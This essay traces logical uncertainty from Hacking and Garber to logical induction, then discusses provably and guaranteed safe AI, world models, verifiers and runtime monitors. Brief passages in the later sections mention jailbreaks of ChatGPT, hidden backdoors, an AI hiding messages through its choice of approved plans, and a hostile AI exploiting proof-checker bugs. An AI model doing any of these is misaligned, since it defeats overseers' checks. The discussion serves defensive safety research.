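Someone who has not looked up the 87,653rd digit of π would intuitively say there is about a 10% chance that it is a 7, but the axioms of probability forbid this credence. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) use this example in *Logical Induction* to introduce logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about a statement that logic already settles but the reasoner has not worked out.

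The conflict follows from the rules of probability. If A implies B, then "A and not B" has probability 0, so P(A) = P(A and B), which cannot exceed P(B). Now let A be the axioms of arithmetic and B a theorem T. Anyone who is certain of the axioms must be certain of T from the start, even if nobody has found a proof. Doubting the axioms slightly doesn't help much, since a credence of 0.999 in them requires a credence of at least 0.999 in T. The claim about π either follows from the axioms or contradicts them, so a person who trusts arithmetic must have a credence in it close to 1 or close to 0, which rules out 0.1.

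The statistician L. J. Savage, one of the founders of modern Bayesianism, complained in 1967 that a person betting on a remote digit of π would have to compute the digit to comply with Bayesian theory, even if the computation cost more than the prize.

### Coherence for reasoners with limited time

I. J. Good, another Bayesian statistician, had recognized the problem by 1950 and proposed a weaker form of coherence for limited reasoners. In later work he described probabilities that change through thinking alone. For example, a chess computer's estimate of its chance of winning can go from 0.5 to 0.9 while it calculates, although the position has not changed.

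In 1967, the philosopher Ian Hacking made the related proposal that the rules of probability should apply to what a person knows about logic rather than to logic itself. Someone who knows that two statements cannot both be true must add their credences to get the credence that one or the other is true. Someone who knows that a statement is a logical truth must give it credence 1. Until they know these things, the rules do not apply. Hacking even allowed for a person who knows both "P" and "if P then Q" but does not know Q because they have not yet put the two together.

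On Hacking's view, the betting argument therefore shows that someone is irrational only if a bookmaker could arrange a sure profit from them using logic they already know. Someone who accepts a losing bet because they don't know the factors of 81,241 is ignorant but not irrational.

The proposal to make coherence depend on a person's logical knowledge is humane, but it gives little guidance on which credence to have before the relevant logical facts are known. It allows a person who has not noticed that two statements conflict to give each a credence of 0.9. Garber, in *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory* (1983), objects that the proposal gives up most of the mathematical structure that made the Bayesian theory useful.

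He also criticizes Good's changing probabilities because they don't determine what to believe after a discovery. Suppose a scientist has credence 0.4 in a hypothesis h and 0.3 in "h and e", where e is some piece of evidence. The scientist then proves that h implies e, so the two credences must become equal. Under the theory, the scientist could lower the first to 0.3, so that the discovery counts against h, raise the second to 0.4, so that it has no effect on h, or move both to 0.6, so that it supports h.

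### Garber's treatment of "A implies B"

Garber developed his own solution in response to a puzzle about Einstein. Astronomers had known for more than half a century that Mercury's orbit shifts slightly more than Newton's theory could explain. In 1915 Einstein showed that general relativity accounted for the shift, and this made him more confident in his theory. Ordinary Bayesian updating cannot explain why, because if the evidence e is already known, its probability is 1, so P(h given e) equals P(h) and e gives the theory h no support. Clark Glymour had presented this as a serious defect in Bayesianism. Garber's answer is that Einstein learned a new logical fact in 1915, namely that his theory implied the shift.

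A Bayesian can represent this kind of learning by treating "h implies e" as a separate statement with no internal structure. Garber compares the result to a pocket calculator that a scientist uses for one problem, rather than a robot that reasons about all of science. The scientist enters h, e and "h implies e" and assigns a credence to each combination of true and false. Coherence still requires credence 1 in statements that are true in every combination, such as "e or not-e". It doesn't constrain the credence in "h implies e" taken alone, because that statement is true in some combinations and false in others.

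One more rule makes the new statement behave like an implication. Whenever h and "h implies e" are both true, e must be true as well:

P(h and e and "h implies e") = P(h and "h implies e")

Garber proved that this rule does not bring omniscience back. There are coherent credences that obey it and still give every such implication a value strictly between 0 and 1, except where a tautology is supposed to imply a contradiction. He also gave an example in which e is already certain:

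| | h implies e | h does not imply e |
|---|---|---|
| h is true | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| h is false | 0.1 | 0.5 |

The credence in h starts at 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4. Proving that h implies e rules out the right-hand column, so the scientist's credence in h becomes 0.3/(0.3 + 0.1) = 0.75. It rises because this scientist thought the implication much more likely if h was true (0.3/0.4 = 0.75) than if it was false (0.1/0.6, or about 0.17). Garber admits he could not find an illuminating general account of when a scientist should think so.

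The same method works for a proof of safety. Suppose an engineer has a credence of 0.6 in the statement "the assumptions imply that this car never exceeds its speed limit". The engineer thinks the team has an even chance of proving the statement within a year if it is true, and no chance if it is false. If a year passes without a proof, the engineer's credence should fall to (0.6 × 0.5)/(0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4), or about 0.43.

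Garber's theory still requires certainty about tautologies in its own small language, and these can be hard to recognize. A formula with 100 basic statements has 2^100 combinations of truth values to check. More seriously, the theory permits unreasonable credences. Someone may treat "the axioms imply that 9 is prime" as an unanalyzed statement and give it a credence of 0.95 without breaking any rule. Garber explains how to revise credences in logical statements, but not how to choose good credences.

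### A market in mathematical statements

Garrabrant and colleagues' theory of logical induction uses an imaginary stock market to assign degrees of belief to mathematical sentences. Every sentence has a share that is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. Each day a market maker posts a price for every share and has to buy or sell at that price. A price of 70 cents represents a credence of 0.7 in the sentence.

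Meanwhile, a slow process publishes theorems. By day *n*, for example, it might have published every statement that has a proof of at most *n* characters from the usual axioms of arithmetic. The market maker has to price sentences long before the process reaches them.

A trader is a rule that uses the history of prices to produce each day's orders, and it can profit when prices are bad. Suppose the market maker always sells "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents, and a trader buys one share a day. If the theorem appears on day 10, the trader has spent $5 on ten shares now worth $10, and it gains another 50 cents every day from then on. The trader never risked losing more than $5, and its gain has no limit. Garrabrant and colleagues call this exploiting the market.

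The exact definition of exploitation has to cover shares whose value nobody knows yet. Each day, one lists every assignment of "true" and "false" to sentences that is consistent with the rules for "and", "or" and "not" and with the theorems published so far. One then works out what the trader's holdings would be worth under each assignment. A trader exploits the market if these values, taken over all days, never fall below some fixed floor but have no ceiling. A market meets the logical induction criterion if no efficient trader exploits it. A trader is efficient if the time it needs to work out its orders for day *n* grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*, which rules out a trader that needs 2^*n* steps.

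This is a weakened version of the rule against Dutch books. A bookmaker with unlimited computing power could still take money from the market maker, but one with realistic limits could not do so forever at bounded risk.

Valuing shares in this way also lets the market price sentences that nobody can prove or refute. Suppose the process proves "A or B" but can never prove either one. A trader who buys ten shares of A at 20 cents and ten of B at 30 cents has spent $5, and the holdings are worth at least $10 under every remaining assignment. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) contrasts this with a simpler prediction market that pays only when someone proves a sentence. Prices in the simpler market would reflect provability, not truth, so an undecidable sentence and its negation would both be worthless, while in Garrabrant's market their prices can still add up to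 $1.

A sentence that is true exactly when its own price is below 50 cents could create a paradox. If traders could buy it at every price below 50 cents and sell it at every other price, no price would be stable. To prevent this, Garrabrant and colleagues require each trader's orders to vary continuously with the prices, so that between a price at which a trader buys and one at which it sells, there is always a price at which it does neither. They use this condition to construct their market, combining more and more traders into a single one and computing prices each day at which that combined trader has almost nothing to gain.

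### What the market's prices achieve

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computer program can meet the criterion, and that many good properties follow from it. Most of the arguments show that someone could make free money from a market that lacked the property in question.

The price of every sentence converges, because if one kept falling below 40 cents and rising above 60, a trader could buy low and sell high forever. The price of every theorem converges to $1, because if one settled at 95 cents, a trader could wait for the proof and then make a certain 5 cents on a new share every day. In the limit, the prices obey the axioms of probability.

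A simpler method, which gives every sentence credence 0 until a proof appears and 1 afterwards, would achieve some of that. Logical induction is more impressive because its prices can become accurate before a proof is found. For example, a program might always output 0, 1 or 2 even though there is no general proof that it does. One can prove the claim for each input by running the program, but the running time grows enormously. The individual claims are easy to write down, and in a logical inductor the price of the *n*th claim on day *n* tends to $1, however long the *n*th computation would take. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who came to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after checking enough of them. If a sequence of claims has no pattern that an efficient method can find, the prices approach the proportion of claims that are true, so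 claims that remote digits of π are 7 should end up at about 10 cents.

The prices are also calibrated, in the following sense. Take an easily generated sequence of sentences that the axioms settle, and pick out those priced at about 80 cents on their day. If the proportion of true sentences among them approaches a limit, that limit is about 80%. But there may be no limit. Suppose the sentences come in blocks of ten, a hundred, a thousand and so on, and one unpredictable digit per block determines whether its sentences are all true or all false. A price of 50 cents is reasonable throughout, but the proportion of true sentences so far will swing back and forth forever.

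All these results are about what happens eventually, and the theory gives no useful limit on how long that takes. The price of the *n*th claim comes within a cent of the right value after some day N, but N might be larger than the number of atoms in the universe. If the first trillion days of prices were replaced with random numbers, the market would still satisfy the criterion, because no trader can make an unlimited profit in a trillion days. The prices are also not guaranteed to be coherent on any particular day. To illustrate a trade, the paper uses a market in which "1 + 1 = 2" costs 90 cents and "1 + 1 ≠ 2" costs 5 cents, which add up to 95 cents instead of a dollar.

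Garrabrant and colleagues describe the algorithm as "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". It shows that credences in logical statements can follow strict and sensible rules without requiring omniscience, which neither Hacking nor Garber had established. But an assessor with a deadline cannot use it to calculate how confident to be in an unproved theorem.

### A number that is almost certainly prime

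A person can calculate a good credence by hand for some mathematical statements. Cryptographic software often needs large prime numbers and usually finds them by applying the Miller–Rabin test to random odd numbers. Suppose a random odd number *n* of 1,024 binary digits passes 20 rounds of the test. How confident should one be that *n* is prime?

Each round uses a random base *a* and the odd number *d* left after dividing *n* − 1 by 2 as many times as possible. It computes the remainder of *a*^*d* on division by *n*, then squares it repeatedly, taking the remainder each time and stopping just before *a*^(*n*−1). If *n* is prime, either the first remainder is 1 or one of the remainders is *n* − 1. If neither happens, *n* is certainly composite, meaning that it is a product of smaller numbers. A composite number sometimes passes by luck. For example, 2,047 = 23 × 89 passes with base 2 but fails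 with base 3. Michael Rabin proved that a composite number passes for at most a quarter of the possible bases.

A composite number passes 20 rounds of the Miller–Rabin primality test, with independently chosen random bases, with probability at most 4^−20, or about 9 in 10^13. Calculating a credence that a number *n* is composite after it passes also requires a prior probability that *n* is composite.

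The prime number theorem supplies it. Around 2^1024, about one number in 710 is prime, and leaving out the even numbers makes this about one in 355. Before the test, the odds that *n* is composite are therefore 354 to 1. A prime always passes, so:

posterior odds that *n* is composite ≤ 354 × 9.1 × 10^−13 ≈ 3.2 × 10^−10

The credence that *n* is composite should be at most about 3 in 10^10. Of 355 trillion random odd numbers of this size, about one trillion are prime, and all of them pass. The other 354 trillion are composite, and on average at most about 322 of them pass. The bound is about 350 times larger than 4^−20 because the software tests about 354 composites for every prime.

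The true figure is much smaller, because very few composites pass for close to a quarter of the bases. In 1993 Ivan Damgård, Peter Landrock and Carl Pomerance proved that if a random number of this size passes even one round, the chance that it is composite is less than 2^−40, again about 9 in 10^13. Neither that result nor the prior of one in 355 applies to a number supplied by a stranger, who may have chosen it to cause trouble. Rabin's bound of 4^−20 still holds as long as the stranger cannot predict the bases. Someone who started with odds of a million to one against the number being prime would finish with a credence of at most about 9 in 10^7 that it is composite.

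These calculations assume that the computer works. In 2021 Google engineers reported that a few processor cores in every several thousand machines sometimes produced wrong results without warning. Suppose that, for any given composite number, there is one chance in a billion that a fault changes the final result from "composite" to "prime". With 354 composites for each prime, this adds about 3.5 in 10^7 to the odds that *n* is composite, roughly a thousand times the mathematical bound. Another 20 rounds on the same machine would reduce the mathematical bound to almost nothing but leave this risk unchanged, so repeating the test on a different machine would help more.

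A full proof that *n* is prime would remove the doubt that comes from using random bases, but it would take longer to compute, which makes a hardware error more likely. So a person could reasonably be more confident that a number is prime if it passed a probabilistic test on two machines than if a single machine had proved it prime.

### Numerical evidence for conjectures

Mathematicians also have credences in conjectures about infinitely many cases, where no random test is available. The most famous example was the Riemann hypothesis, which is closely connected to how the prime numbers are distributed. It states that all the points where a certain function equals zero, apart from one well-understood family, lie on a single vertical line. According to *Levent Alpöge’s AI-assisted Riemann proof claim* (2026), people had checked more than 12 trillion of these zeros and found every one on the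 line. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that Alpöge announced a proof on November 20, 2026, found with the AI model Claude and written so that proof-checking programs could verify it.

Laplace's rule of succession suggests how confident 12 trillion successes should have made anyone before then. The rule starts with credence spread evenly over every possible frequency of success. After N successes and no failures, it gives a probability of (N + 1)/(N + M + 1) that the next M cases will all succeed. The next zero would therefore be nearly certain to be on the line, but the probability that the next 12 trillion would all be on it is only about one half, and the probability that every zero would be is 0. The rule treats zeros as draws from an urn, which is a poor model of mathematics, but it shows that a long run of successes need not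 support a claim about all cases.

Under Bayes' rule, the strength of this evidence depends on how probable the same run of successes would be if the conjecture were false. Suppose someone starts at even odds. If 99 out of 100 false conjectures of this kind would fail within the tested range, the successes raise the credence to 0.99. If half would first fail beyond the range, the credence reaches only 0.67, and testing another trillion cases will hardly change it.

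The Mertens conjecture is a real example of the second possibility. It concerns a running total over the whole numbers, starting from 1. A number adds 1 to the total if it is a product of an even number of different primes (1 itself counts as having none), and subtracts 1 if it is a product of an odd number of them. Numbers divisible by the square of a prime leave the total unchanged. After 6, for instance, the total is −1. The conjecture was that, beyond the first step, the total after *n* numbers is always closer to zero than the square root of *n*. Computers have confirmed this for every *n* up to 10^16, and in that range, after the first few hundred numbers, the total never gets much beyond 60% of the limit. Yet Andrew Odlyzko and Herman te Riele proved in 1985 that the conjecture is false. Their proof gave no counterexample, and the first one may be far too large for anyone to reach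 by counting.

Both conjectures had excellent numerical records, but one way to tell them apart was a comparison with coin tosses. If the additions and subtractions behaved like heads and tails, the total would eventually stray past the square root of *n*, so the Mertens conjecture would be false. It would not stray much further, however, and the Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to a precise version of that statement. I. J. Good and R. F. Churchhouse published this kind of argument in 1968, seventeen years before the disproof. The comparison is imperfect, since the actual totals stay closer to zero than coin tosses would over the range computed so far. But it gave a reason, which more checking could not have given, to expect late counterexamples to the Mertens conjecture and none to the Riemann hypothesis.

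Logical induction also limits confidence in such generalizations. Haim Gaifman suggested in 1964 that a reasoner's credence in a universal claim should approach 1 as the reasoner sees more and more of its instances, and finally all of them. Garrabrant and colleagues explain that no computable method can do this while also becoming coherent in the limit. In their market, the price of a universal claim tends to $1 if the claim has a proof. If the claim is true but has no proof, the price stays below $1 however many instances the traders see. "This program never exceeds the speed limit, whatever its input" is also a universal claim.

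### Whether probability suits necessary truths

Some people will object that this misuses the idea of probability. A coin could have landed the other way, but 81,241 is not prime in any possible world, and there is no series of trials in which it is sometimes prime. A 10% chance that it is prime therefore seems to describe a possibility that does not exist.

The objection is correct about physical chance and frequency, but it does not apply to credence. A person who has not tried dividing 81,241 by anything is in much the same position as the onlooker with the covered coin, but could find the answer by thinking. Garber considers it absurd to treat the two kinds of ignorance differently. He thinks that not knowing the smallest prime above a million is no more irrational than not knowing how many volumes the Library of Congress has.

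Garrabrant and colleagues give an example in which logical uncertainty can't be restated as uncertainty about the world, such as uncertainty about what a computer will print. In their example, someone knows that a computer is running a program to determine whether the 87,653rd digit of π is odd or even. If they are sure of the program and the hardware, the output follows logically from what they already know, but they still can't say what it will be. No observation of the machine's parts would help. They need to do the calculation or let the machine do it.

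A better version of the objection builds on Mahtani's point that the betting and accuracy arguments depend on which worlds one counts. Once one counts impossible worlds, such as those where 81,241 is prime, it is not obvious which to leave out. Hacking includes whatever the person does not know to be impossible, Garber includes every combination of the statements that matter for the problem, and Garrabrant includes whatever the published theorems have not yet excluded. Each choice makes a credence in a theorem depend on how much work someone has done. Two engineers with the same data and assumptions can therefore reasonably have different credences that a design meets its specification if one has spent a month on the proof and the other an afternoon.

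## The case for proving AI systems safe

The physicist Max Tegmark and the AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued in *Provably safe systems* (2023) that people can keep control of AI systems more capable than themselves only by building systems that provably meet human requirements. Proofs would also help the two engineers who disagree because one has worked longer on the mathematics. The engineer who has found a proof can give it to the other, who can check it in much less than a month.

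### What tests leave open

A test can reveal a fault, but a pass shows only that the system behaved well on the inputs tested. Suppose a program takes two whole numbers, each 32 binary digits long. There are 2^64 possible pairs, and a computer testing a billion per second would need nearly 600 years to try them all. A proof covering every pair might fit on a page, just as we can prove that the sum of any two odd numbers is even without checking each pair.

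AI systems accept far more inputs than that, and some of the people supplying them want the system to fail. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that testers spent several months evaluating ChatGPT in detail, yet users found ways around its safety precautions within a day of its release. If one request in a trillion makes a system misbehave, a billion randomly chosen tests have about one chance in a thousand of including such a request. Ordinary users may never send one, but an attacker doesn't choose at random and may be better than the testers at finding one. A malicious developer could also build in a backdoor, which is behavior that appears only after a secret trigger, and use cryptography to make it extremely hard for anyone without the trigger to detect.

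Dalrymple and colleagues compare AI testing to bridge building before engineers had good theories. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade. A deeper understanding of civil engineering later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade, though better materials and inspections presumably helped too. Still, nobody would now argue that a new bridge is safe just because several heavy trucks had crossed it.

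### Proofs from an untrusted author

Dalrymple and colleagues compare finding a proof to finding a needle in a haystack, which is much harder than checking that something is a needle. Finding the factors of 81,241 takes several minutes of division, but anyone can confirm with a single multiplication that it equals 137 × 593. The check is equally reliable whether the factors came from a mathematician, a lucky guess or a known liar.

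Formal proofs work in a similar way. Each line is either an axiom or follows from earlier lines by one of a few fixed rules, and a program called a proof checker confirms this. People can write a checker in a few hundred lines of code, so they can examine it closely even if the proof is too long for anyone to read. An AI could therefore supply both a program and a proof that the program is safe, and humans would need to understand the statement proved but not the program or the proof. The computer scientist Martin Kleppmann makes the same point about language models in *Prediction* (2025), writing, "It doesn't matter if they hallucinate nonsense", because the checker will reject an invalid proof and the AI will have to try again.

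Bayes' rule shows how little the author's reputation matters once a reliable checker has accepted a proof. Suppose only one in ten of an AI's supposed proofs is correct, and a checker accepts every correct proof and one in a million incorrect ones. The odds that a given proof is correct are 1 to 9 before the check and about 111,000 to 1 after the checker accepts it. The odds after acceptance would be only nine times higher for an AI whose proofs were correct half the time.

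The one-in-a-million figure assumes that the AI's mistakes are accidental. An AI that submits 10,000 wrong proofs of a false statement has about a 1% chance of getting one accepted by luck. Its chance may be higher if it looks for a bug in the checker, and real checkers have had such bugs. In the primality test, random bases protected the user even from a stranger who had chosen the number to fool the test. A proof checker makes no random choices, so a hostile author can study it in advance.

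Yudkowsky observed in 2005 that in a consistent formal system, a proof of ten thousand steps is as reliable as a proof of ten. In an informal argument, the risk of error grows with each step. If each step independently has a 99.9% chance of being right, the chance that every step is right is about 99% for ten steps, but only about 0.005% for ten thousand. The rules of a formal proof derive only true statements from true statements, so the last line is true if the axioms are. Consistency alone doesn't guarantee that the last line is true, because a consistent system can have a false axiom, such as "the road is always dry". The computer checking the proof could make a mistake at any step, but this is so rare that ten thousand steps are hardly riskier than ten.

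Tegmark and Omohundro want proofs to extend down to the hardware, because attackers have broken into some formally verified systems through the physical properties of the machines running them. Engineers would start with simple parts such as sensors, memory and processors, and prove from the laws of physics that each part meets its specification and will reveal any tampering. They would then combine the parts into larger systems and use the proofs about the parts to prove properties of the whole. Early products might include a computer that nobody can log in to without the right credentials, a DNA synthesizer that cannot make certain pathogens, and AI chips that work only in one place or for a limited time. Where possible, engineers would replace neural networks with ordinary programs that do the same job and are easier to verify.

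### What counts as guaranteed safe AI

In 2024 Tegmark and Omohundro joined Dalrymple and colleagues in proposing a broader family of methods, which they call guaranteed safe AI. These methods use three components to produce a quantitative safety guarantee for a system. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines mathematically which effects are acceptable. A verifier checks the system against the specification, relative to the world model.

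Suppose an AI controls the cooling of a large battery. The world model describes how the battery heats up under load and cools down when the pumps run. The specification requires the temperature to stay below 60 degrees. Before the AI can change the pump settings, the verifier has to show that, according to the model, the new settings will keep the battery below 60 degrees. Without a world model, engineers could verify only the controller's outputs, for example that it turns up the pumps whenever a sensor reads 50 degrees. They couldn't verify that this keeps the battery cool enough, because that depends on how the battery heats and cools.

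The formal definition, Definition 3.1 in the paper, adds a condition for each component:

- The specification must encode society's criteria for acceptable risk, ideally chosen through collective deliberation.
- The world model must cover all the potential future effects that matter for the specification and, if feasible, should err on the side of caution.
- The verifier must provide a quantitative guarantee that the system satisfies the specification "with respect to the world model". The guarantee can be a proof certificate, a bound on a probability, an asymptotic guarantee or something comparable.

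The definition allows the AI to be built in any way, so it can be a neural network that nobody understands. In the battery example, the verifier has to approve the pump settings, not the network that chose them. This avoids having to prove theorems about billions of learned numbers, a task many researchers regard as hopeless.

Even if every approved action is safe, the AI still has some influence through which one it chooses. An AI choosing among 1,000 approved plans can convey about ten bits of information, since 2^10 is 1,024, and it might use them to pass a hidden message to another system. Some advocates therefore want a proof that the approved answer is also the only correct one. The AI could then convey at most one bit, by giving the answer or declining to.

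Dalrymple and colleagues rank possible versions of each component by how much safety they would provide if they worked. The table shortens their descriptions. The three scales are separate, so a level 3 specification can be paired with a world model of a different level.

| Level | World model | Safety specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions are implicit in the training data and the system | None | No quantitative guarantee |
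| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | Judgments by a group of people | Improvised tests |
| 2 | A learned generator of causal models, tested against models made by people | Ordinary language, interpreted by a black-box AI | A standard set of tests |
| 3 | Causal models with probabilities, fully audited by experts | Hand-written formal rules for limited properties | Tests generated at random from templates |
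| 4 | Models proved to agree with the laws of physics | Formal logic in which neural networks represent some human concepts | An automated search for failures, using only inputs and outputs |
| 5 | None; the specification must hold in every possible world | Formal parts written by AI and all audited by people | The same search, also using the system's internal states |
| 6 | | Hand-written formal rules for comprehensive properties | A method that would cover every input if it ran forever |
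| 7 | | Everything people might want, in all contexts | Levels 5 and 6 combined |
| 8 | | | Level 7, with a known limit on what a finite run has missed |
| 9 | | | A sound upper bound on the probability of failure, which may be 0 |
| 10 | | | Level 9, with a proof short enough for people to read |

Levels 0 and 5 both lack a world model. At level 0 the system depends on assumptions that nobody has written down, while at level 5 it needs none. For example, if a program ends by replacing every number above 100 with 100, its output never exceeds 100, whatever happens outside the program. Most useful safety properties do require a world model. Even a level 4 model based on physics needs other information, because whether a molecule is toxic to people depends on facts about human cells that nobody can deduce from physical laws alone.

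When people cannot write an adequate model by hand, an AI can learn one from data. Many learning methods give wrong answers with high confidence in new situations, so Dalrymple and colleagues recommend keeping a range of models, weighted by their posterior probabilities, instead of choosing one. Calculating those probabilities exactly usually takes too much computing power, but approximations are improving. Yoshua Bengio, one of Dalrymple's co-authors, has worked on theorems that bound the probability of harm under this approach.

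Engineers routinely write specifications at level 3, for example to prevent robots from colliding or to keep drones inside a safe region. A rule that a chatbot must never give harmful advice is much harder to formalize, because whether advice is harmful depends on many facts about the world, and people disagree about borderline cases. An easily measured substitute, such as the number of complaints, might track harm well until a capable AI started to minimize complaints. Specifying the behavior of a whole system rather than one component can help. For example, nobody has a complete formal definition of recognizing a pedestrian correctly, but a collision between a car and a pedestrian is easier to define.

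### Guarantees that contain probabilities

Defenders of guaranteed safe AI argue that there are several kinds of proof, which give different degrees of assurance. They therefore reject some critics' view that a safety guarantee must be either a promise of 100% confidence or a mere estimate. The definition of guaranteed safe AI supports their argument, since it has always allowed probabilistic guarantees.

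In the battery example, a proof certificate might show that the temperature in the model never reaches 60 degrees. If the model includes random pump failures, no such proof may exist, but the verifier might still prove that the probability of reaching 60 degrees within a day is at most one in 10,000. This is a sound bound, meaning that the probability in the model is no higher than the stated figure, although it may be much lower. An asymptotic guarantee is weaker. The verifier might estimate the probability of overheating from simulations and prove that the estimate approaches the right value as the number of simulations grows.

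An asymptotic guarantee with no stated rate has the same defect as the prices in logical induction, because nobody can tell how close today's figure is to the final one. Someone deciding today whether to switch on the battery gets little more from it than from an estimate. Dalrymple and colleagues seem to agree, since they say strong guarantees require a verifier at level 8 or above, where a finite run comes with a stated limit on what it could have missed.

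### Models that are loose but true

Advocates argue that a model of the world can support a proof without being exact, as long as everything in it is true. They are responding to the common objection that no model is exact. For example, if a battery's temperature is really 43.2 degrees, a proof can rely on a model that only places it below 50, but not on one that gives the more precise but false figure of 41.7.

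Suppose another assumption in the model is that the battery warms by at most 8 degrees in a minute, whatever the load. If its temperature is below 50 now, it will stay below 58 for the next minute, which satisfies the requirement to stay below 60. The proof doesn't depend on the exact starting temperature, so it covers a battery at 12, 43.2 or 49.9 degrees.

Researchers call a model of this kind a sound over-approximation. If R is the set of everything the real system could do and M is the set of everything the model allows, the model is sound when R is contained in M. A proof that everything in M is safe then also covers everything in R. But M can include dangerous behavior that would never really happen, so a verifier may reject a safe system. For example, if the engineers knew only that the temperature was below 55, the same reasoning would allow it to reach 63, and the verifier would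 have to reject the pump settings even though a battery at 43.2 degrees would have been fine.

Advocates have suggested a similar test for DNA synthesis. A synthesis machine would not make a virus unless a model showed that none of its proteins could help it enter a human cell. This rule could be safe without anyone having to predict how ill a patient would become. But it would also block some gene therapies, which use viruses to get into cells.

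The same idea helps with people, whose behavior no one can model in a way that is both accurate and understandable. A model of a street can list everything a pedestrian might do without assigning each action a probability, and the verifier then has to establish safety for every action on the list. Uncertainty for which no single probability seems justified is called Knightian uncertainty, after the economist Frank Knight.

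Suppose a car's brakes fail on one trip in a thousand, and a failure causes a collision only if a pedestrian steps into the road. An engineer who thinks pedestrians do this on one trip in a hundred, independently of the brakes, calculates a collision risk of one in 100,000 per trip. A verifier that treats uncertainty about pedestrians as Knightian has to assume that one steps out whenever the brakes fail, so its bound is one in a thousand. That bound is a hundred times higher, but it remains correct if pedestrians start to step out more often, perhaps because they have learned that the cars usually stop.

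Whether a model is sound still depends on facts about the world. If a thermometer read ten degrees too low, for example, the claim "below 50" would be false. Skeptics doubt that anyone can write a model that is both sound and useful for systems that deal with people and language. Dalrymple and colleagues respond that every strategy for making AI safe relies on beliefs about the world that might be wrong, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This is a good reason to write assumptions down, but they may still be false.

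Their other response is less convincing. They argue that AI systems will be very dangerous only if they can reliably carry out complicated plans, and that if an AI can predict the world well enough to do that, sufficiently accurate models must be possible. But an AI that wants to cause harm needs to find only one plan that works and can abandon the ones it is unsure of, while a guarantee has to cover everything the AI might do. The AI's own model might also be impossible for people to audit.

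### How doubt about the model grows with time

A world model can include its own uncertainty, and a footnote by Dalrymple and colleagues gives a simple way to calculate the effect. Suppose a policy, meaning a rule for choosing actions, provably satisfies its specification for *n* steps according to the model. Suppose also that the model has a probability of at most *e* of being wrong at each step. Then:

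credence that the policy satisfies the specification for *n* steps ≥ (1 − *e*)^*n*

The model is right at the first step with probability at least 1 − *e*, and at each later step with probability at least 1 − *e* if it has been right so far. The probability that it is right at all of the first *n* steps is therefore at least (1 − *e*)ⁿ. As long as the model is right, the proof applies and the policy is safe. In the following table, *e* is one in a million and the AI makes ten decisions a second.

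| Steps | Time at ten steps a second | Credence of at least |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 seconds | 0.999 |
| 100,000 | 2.8 hours | 0.905 |
| 1,000,000 | 28 hours | 0.37 |
| 10,000,000 | 11.6 days | 0.00005 |

If a model is wrong once in a million steps, the odds that it has stayed safe are worse than even after little more than a day. For a credence of at least 0.99 over a year of continuous operation, the error rate per step, *e*, would have to be about 3 in 100 billion. These figures leave out any doubt about the proof itself, which would lower them further.

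The formula gives a lower bound, and the real credence can be much higher, because many errors in a model are harmless and errors tend to occur together. If there is a one-in-a-million chance that an engineer entered the battery's size incorrectly, and the model is otherwise perfect, then the model has a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong at each step. But it is either wrong at every step or right at every step, so the probability that it stays right for a million steps, or ten million, is 0.999999.

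The multiplication also requires *e* to limit the chance of an error at each step *given that the model has been right so far*. If *e* is only the overall chance of an error at each step, errors at different steps might never occur in the same run, and the guaranteed minimum chance of getting every step right is 1 − *ne*. With *e* at one in a million, that minimum is still 0.999 for a thousand steps, but it is 0 for a million.

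Dalrymple and colleagues suggest deploying a system for a limited time, after which it must pass verification again or switch to a safe mode. Each proof then covers fewer steps and is easier to find. But dividing a year into short periods doesn't by itself improve the credence for the whole year, because the credences for the periods multiply to the same small number. Shorter periods help only if engineers use the breaks to compare the model with what happened and correct it, or if they are willing to leave the system switched off.

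They also recommend monitoring a system while it runs. In the battery example, a monitor could compare the measured temperature with the model's prediction and switch control to a simple backup when they disagree. The backup might run all the pumps at full speed, which is wasteful but safe. One version of this design requires less proof, because the verifier only has to show that the next couple of steps will leave the battery in a state from which the backup can recover, rather than that the AI will always act safely.

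A monitor is useful even with a guarantee, because the guarantee depends on assumptions and a monitor can detect that some of them have failed. It has to detect this early enough for a backup to work. If the backup takes over when the battery is already at 59 degrees, it may be too late.

### The falling cost of proof

In 2024, proving something about even a fairly simple program took specialists a lot of work. Dalrymple and colleagues expected AI to take over much of this work. They suggested training an AI only on mathematics and computer science and letting it interact only with a theorem prover, so that it would learn little about people or the outside world. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), where Dalrymple worked, has funded research on the other components through its Safeguarded AI programme, including the development of a language for writing world models that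 combine probabilities with Knightian uncertainty.

The prediction about labor was right, though a general-purpose AI did the work. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reported in October that its model Claude, in a collaboration with the company Theorem, had proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries in a few weeks. Verifying a single operating system kernel, seL4, had taken 20 person-years. This comparison slightly undervalues the seL4 work, which proved that the kernel does everything its specification requires, while most of the new theorems are about not crashing.

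Anthropic and Theorem started from existing fuzz tests. In fuzzing, a computer generates huge numbers of inputs, feeds them to a small test program that passes them to the library being tested, and watches for crashes. Claude's task was to prove that no input up to a certain size could cause a crash. There are too many possible inputs to try them all, since the number of possible 64-megabyte files has more than 150 million digits.

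EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports a proof that each of 239 test programs would "exit normally without a crash, memory-safety error or failed assertion" on any input under 64 megabytes. (An assertion is a check in the code that stops the program if something is wrong.) The proof applies to programs that do one thing at a time, are compiled for a type of processor called RISC-V, and have a fixed amount of memory. It also uses a mathematical model of how the Linux operating system behaves. It doesn't rule out other bugs, so a library could meet the guarantee and still return the wrong answer every time.

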